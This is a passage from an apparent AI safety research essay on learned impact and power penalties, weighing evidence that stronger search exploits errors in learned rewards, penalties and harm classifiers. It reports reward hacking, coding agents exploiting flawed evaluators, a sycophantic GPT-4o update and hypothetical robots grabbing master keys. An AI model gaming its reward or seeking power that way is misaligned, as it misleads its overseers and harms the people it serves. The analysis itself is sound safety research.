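Even with a discount factor of 0.996, the learned values may have been some way from the values they would eventually converge to. Suppose a table starts at zero and the best action in some state is to stay there. With the learning rate of 1 that Turner and colleagues used, each update of that action's entry adds one more step of discounted reward, so after 250 updates the entry has reached only 63% of its true value. The agents had at most 120,000 updates to spread over each table. But if every value was too low by the same proportion, the shortfall would cancel when the penalty was divided by the scale, which may be partly why the penalty worked.

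In an early version of the experiments, one agent at a particular penalty setting kept a person from eating sushi. Planners that used the learned auxiliary values behaved well at the same setting, so Turner suspected that the online learning process was to blame, and later confirmed it. The agent was learning its policy while its penalty was still changing. Without the comparison with planners, someone could easily have mistaken the failure for exploitation of a bad estimate.

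### Experiments with exact values

In *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022) computed exact auxiliary values by policy iteration, a form of dynamic programming that alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it. They then used Q-learning to train an agent to maximize task reward minus the exact AUP penalty in the Options and Damage environments.

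Turner and colleagues tested how well the agent would do if someone gave it a new reward function after ten steps. In Options, the AUP agent outscored an agent without a penalty on 780 of 1,000 random reward functions. In Damage, it did so on only 493, so an exact penalty evidently doesn't help with every later goal. They were unsure why the two gridworlds differed.

A signed penalty, which leaves out the absolute value and so rewards the agent for losing power, led to the same behaviour before the new reward arrived. This suggests that the absolute value made no difference in those two gridworlds, though errors in learned values could still make it matter.

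The difference between these results and those of 2019 may not be due to learning, because the later experiments also used a penalty weight of 0.01 instead of 0.67 and 20 auxiliary rewards instead of 30, and their episodes continued after the agent reached the goal. They did not include a second agent with learned auxiliary values under the same conditions. Turner and colleagues add that SafeLife, where the 2020 experiments used a frozen Q-network, is far too large for exact solvers.

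The closest thing to a direct comparison involves a related method. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) gave agents extra reward for remaining able to complete possible future tasks, each defined as reaching some state. To stop agents from interfering with events just to keep tasks possible, the method counts only what the agent could also have achieved after doing nothing. It therefore discourages agents from losing abilities but doesn't penalize them for gaining power.

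They ran the method with exact future-task values and with values from a small neural network that took a starting state and a goal state as inputs. The table gives the average number of side effects per episode.

| Gridworld | No extra reward | Exact values | Learned values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vase in the way | 1 | 0 | 0.12 |
| Box to push aside | 1 | 0 | 0.22 |
| Two boxes and two coins | 2 | 0 | 0.53 |
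| Three boxes and three coins | 3 | out of memory | 1.04 |

The learned values prevented 88% of side effects in the vase gridworld and 65% in the largest one. The exact values prevented all side effects in the three gridworlds where both versions ran. Behaviour was clearly worse with learned values than with exact ones, but exact values were impossible to compute where the learned values did worst.

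The exact agents also used a discount factor of 0.99, while the agents using learned estimates used 0.95. In the gridworld with two coins, the exact agents trained for a million episodes and the others for 100,000. Krakovna and colleagues set the weight on the extra reward as high as possible while the agent could still do its task, but they required full task reward from the exact agents and only 90% from the others. Some of the difference in side effects may therefore have causes other than the network's errors.

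Krakovna and colleagues counted side effects but didn't measure errors in the values. A planner could exploit this method by moving to states where the network overestimates future ability. But vague guidance alone could also explain the extra side effects, as in SafeLife.

No published experiment appears to have measured the exploitation gap for a power penalty. Running one should take little effort, because both of these groups released their code and the gridworlds are small enough for exact planning. The main work would be to add a learned penalty under matching conditions and record where each policy takes the agent.

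### What a worst-case bound guarantees

If the error in the learned Q-values has a known maximum, the error in the penalty can be bounded without computing the exact penalty. With N auxiliary rewards, the AUP penalty is guaranteed to be within ε of its true value if every learned Q-value is within ε/(2N) of its true value. For 30 auxiliary rewards, this guarantee requires each Q-value's error to be at most 1/60 of the error allowed in the penalty.

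Turner and colleagues use this to prove convergence. The auxiliary Q-values converge under Q-learning, then the penalty does, then the penalized reward, and finally the Q-function the agent learns for that reward. The proof assumes a learning rate that shrinks over time, but not too quickly. The experiments kept the rate at 1, so the proof doesn't strictly cover them. A constant rate is usually harmless if every action has a predictable result, because there is no noise to average out.

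Convergence describes what happens after unlimited experience. A designer who stops training earlier needs to know how much a remaining error can cost. Let ε be the largest possible error in the weighted and scaled penalty at any one step. Over a whole episode, the estimated return of any policy can then differ from its exact return by at most

ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε / (1 − γ)

Let *c* be the policy that the planner chooses and *b* the policy with the best exact return. The exact return of *c* is at least its estimated return minus ε/(1 − γ). Its estimated return is at least as high as that of *b*, since the planner chose it. And the estimated return of *b* is at least its exact return minus ε/(1 − γ). Putting these together,

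exact return of *c* ≥ exact return of *b* − 2ε / (1 − γ)

At γ = 0.996, the planner can lose up to 500ε. In a 20-step episode, the same argument gives about 39ε.

The loss can come arbitrarily close to this limit. Suppose the robot must settle permanently in one of two rooms, and the learned penalty is ε too high in the better room and ε too low in the worse one. The robot will choose the worse room even if it loses nearly 2ε at every step by doing so.

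With the default settings of the AUP gridworlds, the whole task is worth 1. To keep the possible loss below 1 over 20 steps, the scaled penalty must be accurate to about 0.04. If we ignore errors in the scale itself, every learned Q-value must then be accurate to within about 2% of a typical auxiliary value, or 0.15% for a task with no end. Few people would expect a neural network to be that accurate in every state it might encounter.

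A bound like this is useful because it holds however hard the planner searches, since no error is larger than ε. But establishing ε by direct comparison requires checking the learned penalty against the exact one for every state and action, and a designer who can do that could use the exact penalty instead.

### Why a small average error is not enough

Neural networks are trained and tested on average error, which is much easier to measure than the largest error. If a learned penalty has a mean squared error of 0.0001 on its training data, every estimate could be off by 0.01, or 9,999 estimates out of 10,000 could be perfect and one off by 1.

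At γ = 0.996, the learned penalty can underestimate a policy's total penalty by up to 2.5 if the policy never leaves the states with errors of 0.01, and by up to 250 if it can stay in the one state where the error is 1. A low average error limits the damage from policies that stay close to the training data, but this guarantee weakens as policies move away from it.

The difference matters for a theorem about AI agents with learned safety objectives. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) designs an agent meant to be corrigible, meaning it accepts correction and shutdown. The agent maximizes a weighted sum of five components, in descending order of weight: waiting for human approval, keeping the off-switch working, telling the truth, having little impact on the world, and doing the task. The impact component is a version of AUP for agents that can't observe the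 whole state. Gaps between the weights keep task reward from outweighing safety.

Suppose waiting for approval always improves the true objective by at least a margin Δ, compared with acting alone. An agent that often acted alone would then lose a lot of true value. Nayebi shows that if the learned objective is never wrong by more than ε and the planner is perfect, the agent acts alone with probability at most 4ε/Δ. Similar arguments bound the probability of lying and of making high-impact choices. If all three margins are 1 and ε is 0.01, the total probability of failure is at most 12%. Raising the weights would widen the margins, but it would also magnify the errors in the learned components, just as raising λ does.

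The paper's abstract says that the result holds if each component is "learned to mean-squared error ε". The theorems make the much stronger assumption that the error stays below ε for every possible history, rather than on average over the training data, the agent's own behaviour or any other distribution. Nayebi's workshop version of *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, published in February 2026, has the same wording and assumption. With the penalty that is off by 1 in one case out of 10,000, the bound on the probability of failure would be 12, which rules out nothing.

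The version for tasks with many steps also requires each safety margin to exceed the most that one choice could change all later rewards combined. Nayebi notes that raising the largest weight can't satisfy this when the discount factor γ is 1/2 or more, and suggests clipping the rewards to tighten the limit on later changes. But with the limit as the theorem states it, the condition fails whenever γ is 1/9 or more, because the margin for low impact is always smaller than the weight on low impact, and the three components above it all have larger weights. Agents that plan ahead use much higher values of γ.

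Nayebi concludes that the remaining challenge is the usual machine-learning problem of data coverage and generalization. But the proof requires coverage of every history the agent could bring about, which a held-out test set drawn from the training data can't establish. In a gridworld, researchers could check the assumption directly by finding the largest error in the table, then measure how close a planner's actual loss comes to the bound.

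## Whether stronger search makes the exploitation worse

A learned penalty with a small average error may work with a weak planner but fail with a strong one. No published experiment appears to have varied the strength of search against a learned power penalty while also tracking the exact penalty. Better planning did no visible harm in the AUP gridworlds, but they were too small to settle the question. Almost all the other evidence concerns learned rewards rather than power penalties.

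### More candidates, sharper selection and better policies

A planner that compares more candidates is more likely to come across an error in the learned penalty. Suppose one in every thousand plans the cleaning robot generates involves taking the caretaker's master key. Suppose also that the penalty doesn't count the power this gives the robot, so such a plan always scores best. If the robot compares ten plans, there is a 1% chance that at least one involves taking the key. If it compares 1,000, the chance is 63%.

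Sharper selection changes how the planner chooses among the plans it already has. As in the shortcut example, a planner can weight each plan by exp(β × estimated score), and a higher β makes it favour the best-scoring plans more. Engineers often call 1/β the temperature, so a lower temperature means sharper selection. If none of the ten plans takes the key, sharper selection can't make the robot take it.

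A more capable policy proposes different plans. It might propose taking the key half the time, or having the key copied, which no earlier policy had tried. But it might also find good ways to do the job without the key, so it's less obvious that greater capability should make exploitation worse.

Many experiments change several of these at once. Best-of-*n* sampling draws *n* options and keeps the one with the highest score, so it adds candidates while selecting as sharply as possible. Reinforcement learning keeps changing the policy that proposes the candidates.

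### Gao's curves and their successors

Gao and colleagues, who saw the true score of optimized answers rise and then fall, also found formulas for the curve. They measured how far optimization had moved the policy by its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the starting policy, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For best-of-*n* this is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, or about 5.9 for *n* = 1,000 and 10 for *n* = 60,000. If *d* is the square root of the divergence, the gain in true score from best-of-*n* is roughly

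gain = d × (a − b × d)

where *a* and *b* are constants fitted to the data. The gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and then declines. In the formula for reinforcement learning, log *d* replaces the *d* inside the brackets.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using results for *n* up to 1,000, and the formula predicted the results up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller *b*, so their curves peaked later. Reinforcement learning used far more divergence than best-of-*n* to get a similar result, so equal divergence doesn't mean equal search strength across methods.

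The formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train a policy directly on preferences, without a separate reward model, according to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024). Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added the amount of training data. With M comparisons and a divergence of K, they found that the gain grows roughly as

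√min(log M, K)

In their experiments, a reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied the true preferences, and much smaller reward models learned from those preferences. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results.

It implies that once K passes log M, searching harder brings no further gain and, Aouad and colleagues warn, risks over-optimization. More data raises this limit slowly. When data are the constraint, a designer with 1,000 comparisons would need 1,000⁴, or a trillion, to double the achievable gain. But the divergence of best-of-*n* also grows only as log *n*, so the number of candidates can rise roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons.

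### A planner searching against learned rewards

Unlike a language model, a planner chooses again at every step, and its earlier choices affect which states it can reach. In *Goodhart in the Planner*, Bakshi and Bose (2026) tested such a planner on simulated robots. At each step, the planner starts with a plan from a cloned policy, which is trained to imitate recorded behaviour, and makes 256 noisy versions of that plan, each 20 steps long. A learned scorer rates every version. The planner then averages the versions, giving more weight to those with higher scores, executes the first action of the average, and repeats from the new state.

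In their main experiment, Bakshi and Bose isolated the effect of sharper selection by varying the temperature from 3 (gentle search) to 0.01 (hard search) while keeping the number of plans at 256. The planner used the true simulator to predict where each plan would lead, so they could measure the effect of the scorer's errors by comparing the scorer with a perfect one that used the true reward.

Each scorer was a small neural network trained on pairs of clips, with the better clip in each pair labelled. For two walking robots, HalfCheetah and Hopper, crowd workers labelled the pairs and agreed with the true ranking on 73% and 64% of them, respectively. For a robot arm that had to open a drawer, slide a plate or open a window, a program produced noisy labels that were right 86% to 88% of the time. Bakshi and Bose also labelled some pairs themselves, without knowing which clip had the higher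 return. One of them labelled 300 drawer pairs and agreed with the true ranking on 97.6% of those where they could see a difference.

The table gives average true return.

| Task and labels | Cloned policy, no search | Learned scorer, gentle | Learned scorer, hard | Perfect scorer, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, 2,000 crowd labels | 412 | 480 | 262 | 980 |
| Hopper, 2,000 crowd labels | 502 | 468 | 356 | 396 |
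| Drawer, 500 synthetic labels | 898 | 707 | 504 | 1,090 |
| Drawer, 300 human labels | 898 | 851 | 216 | 1,090 |
| Plate, 500 synthetic labels | 1,111 | 950 | 436 | 1,139 |

Harder search lowered true return in every row. With the human labels, gentle search opened the drawer in all 20 runs, while hard search never opened it. The cloned policy also opened it every time.

The Hopper result is weak evidence of exploitation, because performance also fell with a perfect scorer, from 575 with gentle search to 396 with hard search. The robot tended to fall over, and a 20-step plan is too short to predict that. On the other tasks in the table, hard search with a perfect scorer beat the cloned policy, so the losses there come mainly from the learned scorer.

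The human labels for the drawer task were accurate but apparently did badly because the labeller had marked 55 of the 300 pairs as too close to call. When Bakshi and Bose instead ranked all 300 pairs by true return, hard search opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs. When they correctly ranked only the other 245, it never opened the drawer, and the arm pulled at the air about 10 cm short of the handle. Human labels weren't always worse than synthetic ones, however. On the plate task, hard search scored 1,066 with 300 human labels and 499 with synthetic labels for the same pairs.

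More labels helped with the drawer but not the plate. With 2,000 synthetic labels, harder search raised the drawer score from 899 to 948 but still cut the plate score from 977 to 319. Labelling the planner's own behaviour helped more than adding ordinary labels.

On the window task, search helped with every number of labels. True return was 295 when the planner weighted all plans equally and between 375 and 392 with hard search. Adding noise to the cloned plan did less damage than on the other tasks, and the scorer raised return by more than the noise had lowered it. Most of the states the robot visited were outside the labelled data even without search, so unfamiliar states alone don't make a scorer exploitable.

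### More candidates and a stronger optimizer

Bakshi and Bose also tested best-of-*n* on single actions. With a scorer trained on 500 pairs, picking the best of 16 noisy actions gave a true return of 530 on the drawer and 375 on the plate, while taking a single noisy action gave 755 and 878. With 2,000 pairs, selection beat the single noisy action for every *n* they tried.

A different planner samples plans, keeps the best ones and samples again around them, so its proposals move towards high scores. It was the strongest optimizer tested with the perfect scorer, but with learned scorers it was also better at finding plans whose high scores were wrong. It did worst on the arm, and its return on the plate task fell to between 68 and 79, with no successes.

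Results elsewhere are milder. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) pools 60 robot cases with imperfect scorers. Going from one candidate to 75 raised safe completion from 43.8% to 47.0% and lowered safety violations from 10.3% to 9.1%. With a perfect scorer, safe completion rose to 49.8% and violations fell to 4.5%. The imperfect scorers therefore achieved about half of the possible gain in safe completion but only a fifth of the possible reduction in violations. On one group of human-safety tasks, which the paper singles out for strong reward hacking, safe completion fell from 82% with 30 candidates to 70% with 75.

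*Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reports that search guided by a learned verifier loses its advantage over repeated sampling as the number of samples grows, because the verifier sometimes discards every valid line of reasoning. The problem is worse on hard and unfamiliar questions. But *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale* (2025) reports state-of-the-art results on several reasoning benchmarks from having a model generate many answers and check them itself. So adding candidates doesn't reliably worsen results, and the effect depends largely on how accurate the scores are.

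### Why held-out accuracy gave no warning

Designers usually test a scorer on labelled examples that they kept out of training. In Bakshi and Bose's experiments, the scorers ranked between 75% and 97% of held-out pairs correctly. The most accurate was the human-label scorer with which hard search never opened the drawer.

Held-out pairs test a scorer on recorded behaviour, but the planner uses it to rank 256 variations on a single plan. The scorer trained on 500 drawer labels ranked 88% of held-out pairs correctly, but its correlation with true return on the planner's variations was only 0.07. The Hopper scorer's correlation with true reward was 0.08 on single steps in the labelled data and 0.66 on the planner's variations. Another drawer scorer, which used camera images, had almost the same held-out accuracy as the first, but hard search against it opened the drawer in 1 of 10 runs, compared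 with 11 of 20 for the first.

Bakshi and Bose show that when a planner weights plans by exp(β × learned score), the plans' average true return rises with β exactly as long as learned and true scores are positively correlated under the current weighting. The correlation has to hold among the plans the planner weights most heavily, and these change as search gets stronger.

The score of the behaviour the robot carried out is not a reliable warning either. With synthetic drawer labels, it rose while true return fell. With human labels, and on the plate task, both fell. Bakshi and Bose suggest that in those cases the plans looked good when the planner chose them but did not hold up once it replanned. A designer who logged the estimated penalty of executed behaviour would notice the failures where the score fell but miss the one where it rose.

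*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) found a similar mismatch in creative writing. Some of the reward models it compared reasoned before judging two stories, and others answered directly. The reasoning models were more accurate on a fixed test set at every size, but policies trained against the direct models reached a higher peak quality in seven of eight matched comparisons. The training methods also differed, so the reasoning itself may not be the cause. Quality was also scored by another learned model, so human readers might rank the policies differently.

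All these experiments are small or artificial. Bakshi and Bose used simulated robots, small networks, two human labellers and ten runs for most results. Still, the experiments give good reason to test a learned penalty on the plans its planner compares.

### When success and failure rise together

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) show in *CriticHack* that optimization can make one particular failure more common while overall success improves, so designers who measure only overall success could miss it. They trained a policy to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using a reward model called Robometer that scores camera images of each attempt. In a "wrong-object failure", the robot opened the upper drawer instead.

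Before training, the policy succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. Training against Robometer raised success by 10.2 percentage points and wrong-object failures by 10.9. When Luo and colleagues used the simulator's record of task completion as the reward, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-object failures rose by 1.6, which is within the margin of error. On a physical robot arm, training against Robometer raised wrong-object failures from 8.3% to 24.2% of trials.

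Two standard checks missed this. Task success went up, and Robometer scored a random success above a random failure 85% of the time. But most failures were attempts that made no progress and scored very low. Successes outscored wrong-object failures only 54% of the time.

Luo and colleagues explain the result with a simple rule. Under gentle optimization, an outcome becomes more common if it scores higher on average than competing outcomes. Wrong-object failures averaged 0.61 and successes 0.64, while the average over all attempts was 0.32, so training increased both. The rule correctly predicted the direction of change in all nine of their studies, and they made seven of the predictions before training. In one arrangement of a block-stacking task, it predicted that wrong-object failures would increase, and they then rose from 20% to 69%.

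Under hard optimization, the outcome with the highest scores comes to dominate. In a smaller experiment, the policy could choose only among 24 fixed inputs, and one training method concentrated its choices on the top-scoring ones. Wrong-object failures then displaced successes in both runs.

To apply this to a power penalty, suppose 80% of the robot's plans fail to finish the job and score 0. Another 10% finish it without the master key and score 1. The remaining 10% finish it with the key and have an exact score of −1, but their estimated penalty is too low. The planner weights plans by exp(β × estimated score).

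| Estimated score of key plans | β | Finish without key | Finish with key | Average exact score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 0 | 10% | 10% | 0 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 36% | 24% | 0.12 |
| 0.8 | 10 | 88% | 12% | 0.76 |
| 1.2 | 2 | 28% | 42% | −0.14 |
| 1.2 | 10 | 12% | 88% | −0.76 |

If key plans score 0.8, weak search more than doubles the rate at which the robot takes the key, even though the average exact score improves. The rate peaks at about 29% when β is near 3.5, then falls because plans without the key score higher. If key plans score 1.2, strengthening the search keeps making things worse. So stronger search can reduce exploitation when the underestimate is too small to give a powerful plan the highest score.

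Lambert's *Over-Optimization and RLHF’s Bad Reputation* describes a similar case in a deployed system. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o using a reward signal based partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new version agreed with almost anything users told it, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. Offline benchmarks had looked good and test users had preferred it. Some expert testers felt that something was off, but no deployment test measured sycophancy.

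### More capable policies

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested the role of capability more directly. They wrote nine flawed reward functions for four simulated settings (road traffic, a COVID outbreak, insulin dosing and an Atari game) and trained policies of different sizes on them. Because the rewards were written rather than learned, the errors were in the measure itself, as when AUP ignores the key on the hook.

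As policies grew, true reward fell in five of the nine cases, and in four of them the behaviour changed abruptly. In one traffic simulation, the policy controlled a car merging onto a highway and earned reward for a high average speed. Smaller policies merged and slowed the other cars a little. Larger policies stopped the car on the ramp, which stranded its passengers but raised the average speed because highway traffic never had to slow down. A designer who tested only the smaller policies would have had little warning of this change.

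In the other four cases, larger policies did not cause this harm. In the Atari game, for example, Pan and colleagues rewarded a plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, although the true objective was to score points. Larger policies generally survived longer and so scored more points.

Gao and colleagues found no sign that larger policies exploit learned rewards more than smaller ones do. For policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, the true score peaked at almost the same divergence, and the gap between learned and true scores was nearly the same. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) still cites this result on policy size, but cautions that it covers only two sizes.

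Recent evidence from coding agents is mixed. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) found that models in one coding environment began to exploit its flawed evaluator only above a certain size, and only once direct probes could detect some understanding of how the evaluator worked. That looks more like Pan's abrupt shifts. But *SpecBench* (2026) found that stronger models generally had a smaller gap between their visible and hidden test scores, though even the best had some gap. Strong and weak models did almost equally well on the visible tests, but the stronger ones were more likely to have built something that worked.

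Comparisons between models are hard to interpret because the models also differ in how developers trained them. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a review of this research, draws no general conclusion about the effect of scale from them. It cites a comparison within one model family, in which DeepSeek-V3 exploited flaws in 0.6% of cases and a version with further reinforcement learning did so in 13.9%. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that optimization pressure in training matters more than size.

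### From learned rewards to learned penalties

Underestimating a plan's penalty raises its score just as overestimating its reward does, so the result about correlations also applies to penalties. Strengthening the search increases average power if and only if the exact penalty and the estimated score are positively correlated among the plans the planner currently favours.

The drawer experiment also suggests a difficulty specific to AUP. The experiment's scorer could rank clips that differed clearly but not clips that were close, and the planner needed rankings of the close ones. An AUP penalty also depends on a close comparison, because the values of an action and the no-op often differ only slightly over a single step.

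There are three main reasons for doubting that penalties would fail in the same way. One is that the estimated penalty can't fall below zero, whereas a learned reward may have no upper limit. If the designer knows the task reward R exactly, this has a useful consequence. The planner chooses a plan *c* over doing nothing only if

R(c) − λP̂(c) ≥ R(no-op)

and since the estimated penalty P̂ is never negative, R(c) is at least R(no-op). However hard it searches, a planner that evaluates its plans this way can't choose one that does worse at the task than doing nothing. A learned reward gives no such protection, and the arm that pulled at the air shows what can happen without it.

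The guarantee covers only the task, though. Even with the floor, an error can hide most of a plan's exact penalty, as in the example of the caretaker's key.

Another difference is the no-op, which always has a penalty of zero, so a planner that overestimates every other penalty will do nothing. But a safe option doesn't help if an error makes another option score higher. In the drawer task, all the planner's candidates were variations on a plan that worked, and hard search still moved away from that plan.

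### Whether a stronger agent also estimates power better

The remaining reason to doubt that stronger search makes the exploitation worse is that a more capable agent may also estimate power more accurately. A developer who can train a better planner can probably use the same larger networks and more accurate world models to train better auxiliary Q-functions. Experiments that strengthen the search while holding the scorer fixed don't test this possibility.

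If errors are random, they wouldn't have to shrink very much to offset a search over more alternatives. In the earlier example where the planner should do nothing, errors had a 21% chance of making at least one of ten alternatives look better. With 1,000 alternatives, the chance stays at 21% if the errors shrink to 57% of their former size.

Several results support this view. In the 2022 experiments, larger reward models gave later and higher peaks. Raychev and colleagues found that direct-answer reward models kept improving the policy even when they were larger than the policy. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained policies against a weak verifier and a strong one, which agreed with a reference panel on 76% to 82% and 92% of judgements, respectively. The policy's quality peaked partway through training with the weak verifier but was still improving at the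 end with the strong one.

The most relevant case may be training directly on preferences, where the policy is also its own implicit reward model, so a larger model is both a stronger optimizer and a better estimator. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* reports that a model with 6.9 billion parameters over-optimized less than one with 1 billion.

Improving the agent doesn't automatically improve the estimates, however. In SafeLife, the Q-network stayed frozen while the policy improved. An agent may accurately predict what a master key would let it do and still take the key, if a separate network computes the penalty and gives the key no value. The agent's better knowledge makes the penalty more accurate only if designers use that knowledge to compute it. Errors that come from missing experience, like the untried doors in the service corridor, may not shrink at all with a larger network.

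I think the argument is persuasive for random errors but much less so for these blind spots. A gridworld experiment could test this by running planners of increasing strength against a frozen penalty, a penalty from a larger network trained on the same data, and the exact penalty. If better estimation keeps up with better search, stronger planners should gain no more power than weaker ones under the larger network's penalty, even if they do under the frozen one.

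## Training against classifiers of harm and power-seeking

Few experiments test planners that optimize against a Q-based power penalty, but researchers have trained many systems against learned penalties from harm classifiers, which are models trained on labelled examples to score text or actions for harm or power-seeking. Most of the evidence concerns harmful text. One set of experiments penalizes power, but measures it with labels instead of attainable utility.

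### From labels to a penalty

To build such a penalty for the cleaning robot, designers could ask people to watch thousands of recorded actions and mark those that gave the robot more control over the office than its job required. They would then train a model to predict the probability *h* that a labeller would mark a new action. They would subtract λh from the task reward during training, or from each option's score when the robot chooses what to do.

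An auxiliary Q-function estimates what an action makes possible, while a classifier scores how the action looks, so the classifier can sometimes catch actions that an AUP penalty misses. When a cleaning robot takes a master key from its hook, the exact AUP penalty is small, because the robot could have waited and taken the key one step later. A labeller who watches the robot pocket the key will probably still flag the action. Fitting a classifier to labels also involves no bootstrapping, so errors don't build up along a path as they do in Q-learning.

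The disadvantage is that power often isn't visible. An access card looks the same whether it opens one cupboard or the whole building. Exact Q-functions would give the two cards very different values, but a classifier that receives only a camera image would give them the same score.

A probability also cannot exceed 1, so the penalty cannot exceed λ. Suppose λ is 0.5, taking the key adds 0.2 in task reward, and taking over the building's whole lock system adds 0.6. Even if the classifier correctly scores both actions 1, taking the key nets −0.3 and taking over the lock system nets +0.1, so the robot takes over the lock system. Designers can reduce this problem by asking labellers how much power an action brings instead of whether it brings any.

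For a classifier, the judgments that careful labellers would give correspond to the exact penalty. If the labellers overlook a way of gaining power, even a classifier that matches their judgments perfectly will fail to flag it.

### Power and harm in text games

In 2023, Pan, Chan and colleagues released MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of 134 choice-based text games with more than 572,000 scenarios. Labels record whether each choice involves any of 13 ethical violations, such as deception, stealing or killing, and whether it makes other characters worse off. They also record four kinds of power, defined as effects on physical energy, money, other characters' well-being and social standing. An agent's power is the sum of these effects over a game, so it measures what the agent's choices changed rather than what the agent could have gone on to achieve.

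The benchmark came with a Q-learning agent that pursued game points and a second version of that agent with an "artificial conscience". The conscience was a language model that scored every choice for immorality, harm to others and power-seeking. When a score exceeded a threshold, training subtracted a fixed penalty from the choice's Q-value.

In *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025) retrained both agents on ten of the games. They also tested a method that needs no retraining and instead mixes the points-seeking agent's action probabilities with probabilities from new classifiers, each trained on other games to detect one kind of harm or power. In the table, points are a percentage of those available, and power and violations are scaled so that a random player scores 100.

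| Agent | Points | Power | Ethical violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 12.0 | 100 | 100 |
| Trained for points | 29.7 | 164 | 162 |
| Trained with artificial conscience | 27.7 | 106 | 106 |
| Half points-seeking agent, half classifier | 15.6 | 96 | 100 |
| Classifier alone | 11.9 | 88 | 95 |

The artificial conscience removed about 90% of the power that the points-seeking agent gained beyond random play, and lowered its score by 2 points. Mujtaba and colleagues scored all the agents with the benchmark's labels, so an agent couldn't get a good result merely by choosing actions that the conscience misclassified. This is evidence against the idea that any policy trained against a power classifier will soon exploit the classifier's errors. But training lasted only 50,000 steps per game, and results varied widely between games. For the points-seeking agent, the standard deviation of each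 power measure across games was about as large as the measure's average.

The labels also allow a comparison between learned penalties and something like exact ones. An "oracle" agent that used the benchmark's own labels to avoid violations and power reduced the money measure to 39, while an agent that followed only the money classifier reduced it to 92. For physical power, the figures were 56 and 89. The classifiers did better on some violations than on power, reducing killing to 50, though the oracle reduced it to 30. Some of these gaps may arise because the classifier agents sampled from probabilities and could pick a choice that their classifier scored as worse.

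The classifiers for the four kinds of power caught between 85% and 89% of the positive examples. But positive examples are rare, and the published accuracy scores imply that only 11% to 30% of the choices these classifiers flagged were positive. Mujtaba and colleagues consider false alarms less risky than misses because they make agents more cautious. False alarms can also make agents worse at the task, and points fell by nearly half when the classifiers had half the weight in choosing actions.

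Steering an agent away from one kind of harm sometimes led it to another. Killing, physical harm and power-seeking tended to rise and fall together, but deception and spying moved in the opposite direction. Mujtaba and colleagues attribute this to games in which lying is the milder alternative to violence. A power penalty that covers only some kinds of power could likewise push an agent towards seeking the other kinds.

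### Scorers in place of Q-functions

Overman and Bayati keep the AUP formula but replace its Q-functions with arbitrary scorers. In their MACHIAVELLI experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated how useful each choice was, and five copies of a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, each scored it on one ethical concern, such as honesty or fairness. The penalty compared each choice with the safest available choice rather than with a no-op. After each step, the method raised λ if it had detected an avoidable violation and otherwise lowered it slightly.

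In one game, the agent committed violations at a rate of 21.5% without a penalty. With a target of 10%, the rate was 10.9% and the average reward fell from 54 to 49. With a target of 15%, the rate was 12.7% and the reward was about the same as without a penalty.

The evaluation labels here are less independent than in Mujtaba and colleagues' tests. Separate calls to Sonnet 4.5 detected the violations, so the same model rated the choices, supplied the signal used to set λ, and measured the result. If the detector misses half of all violations, a detected rate of 10% means a true rate of 20%, and λ will settle at a level that permits the higher rate.

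Overman and Bayati also prove a result about errors in the scorers. Let σ be the sum of the largest errors each scorer can make. The penalty for any action can then be wrong by at most 2σ. Suppose that every harmful action would have a penalty of at least κ if the scorers were perfect, and that no action is more than B more useful than the safe one. Any λ of at least

B / (κ − 2σ)

then keeps the agent from choosing a harmful action. With B = 10 and κ = 10, this is 1 for perfect scorers and about 1.7 when σ = 2. When σ reaches 5, the formula gives no safe value of λ at all. Like the worst-case bounds for AUP, the guarantee depends on the largest errors anywhere.

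### Cost models in language-model training

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which fits a reward model to people's comparisons of responses and then trains the language model to score well on it. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) replaced the single reward model with two models. Crowdworkers compared responses separately for helpfulness and harmfulness and labelled each one safe or harmful. The researchers trained a reward model on the helpfulness comparisons and a cost model on the harmfulness comparisons and safety labels.

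The cost model's training loss has one part that teaches it to give the more harmful response in each pair a higher cost, and another that teaches it to give harmful responses positive costs and harmless ones negative costs. The language model is then trained to maximize the average reward while keeping the average cost below a limit. In practice, this means maximizing R − λC, where R is the learned reward, C is the learned cost, and λ rises when the average cost is over the limit and falls when it is under.

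Dai and colleagues tried seven fixed values of λ between 0.01 and 100, and none did as well as this adjustment on helpfulness and harmlessness together. Using the raw output of an ordinary safety classifier as the cost reduced harm much less than using their cost model.

Dai and colleagues first require every response to be safe, then relax this to a limit on the average cost because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee the stricter version. An average lets very safe responses offset harmful ones. If 95% of responses have a cost of −2 and 5% have a cost of +10, the average is −1.4, which is below a limit of zero. So even with a perfect cost model, a language model can satisfy the constraint and still produce some harmful responses.

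Crowdworkers nevertheless labelled only 2.45% of responses to test prompts as harmful after three rounds of training, down from 53.08% for the original model. Because these labels came from people, the improvement wasn't just a better score from the cost model. But each round collected new responses from the latest model and trained new reward and cost models, so the experiment doesn't show how long a single fixed cost model would have remained reliable.

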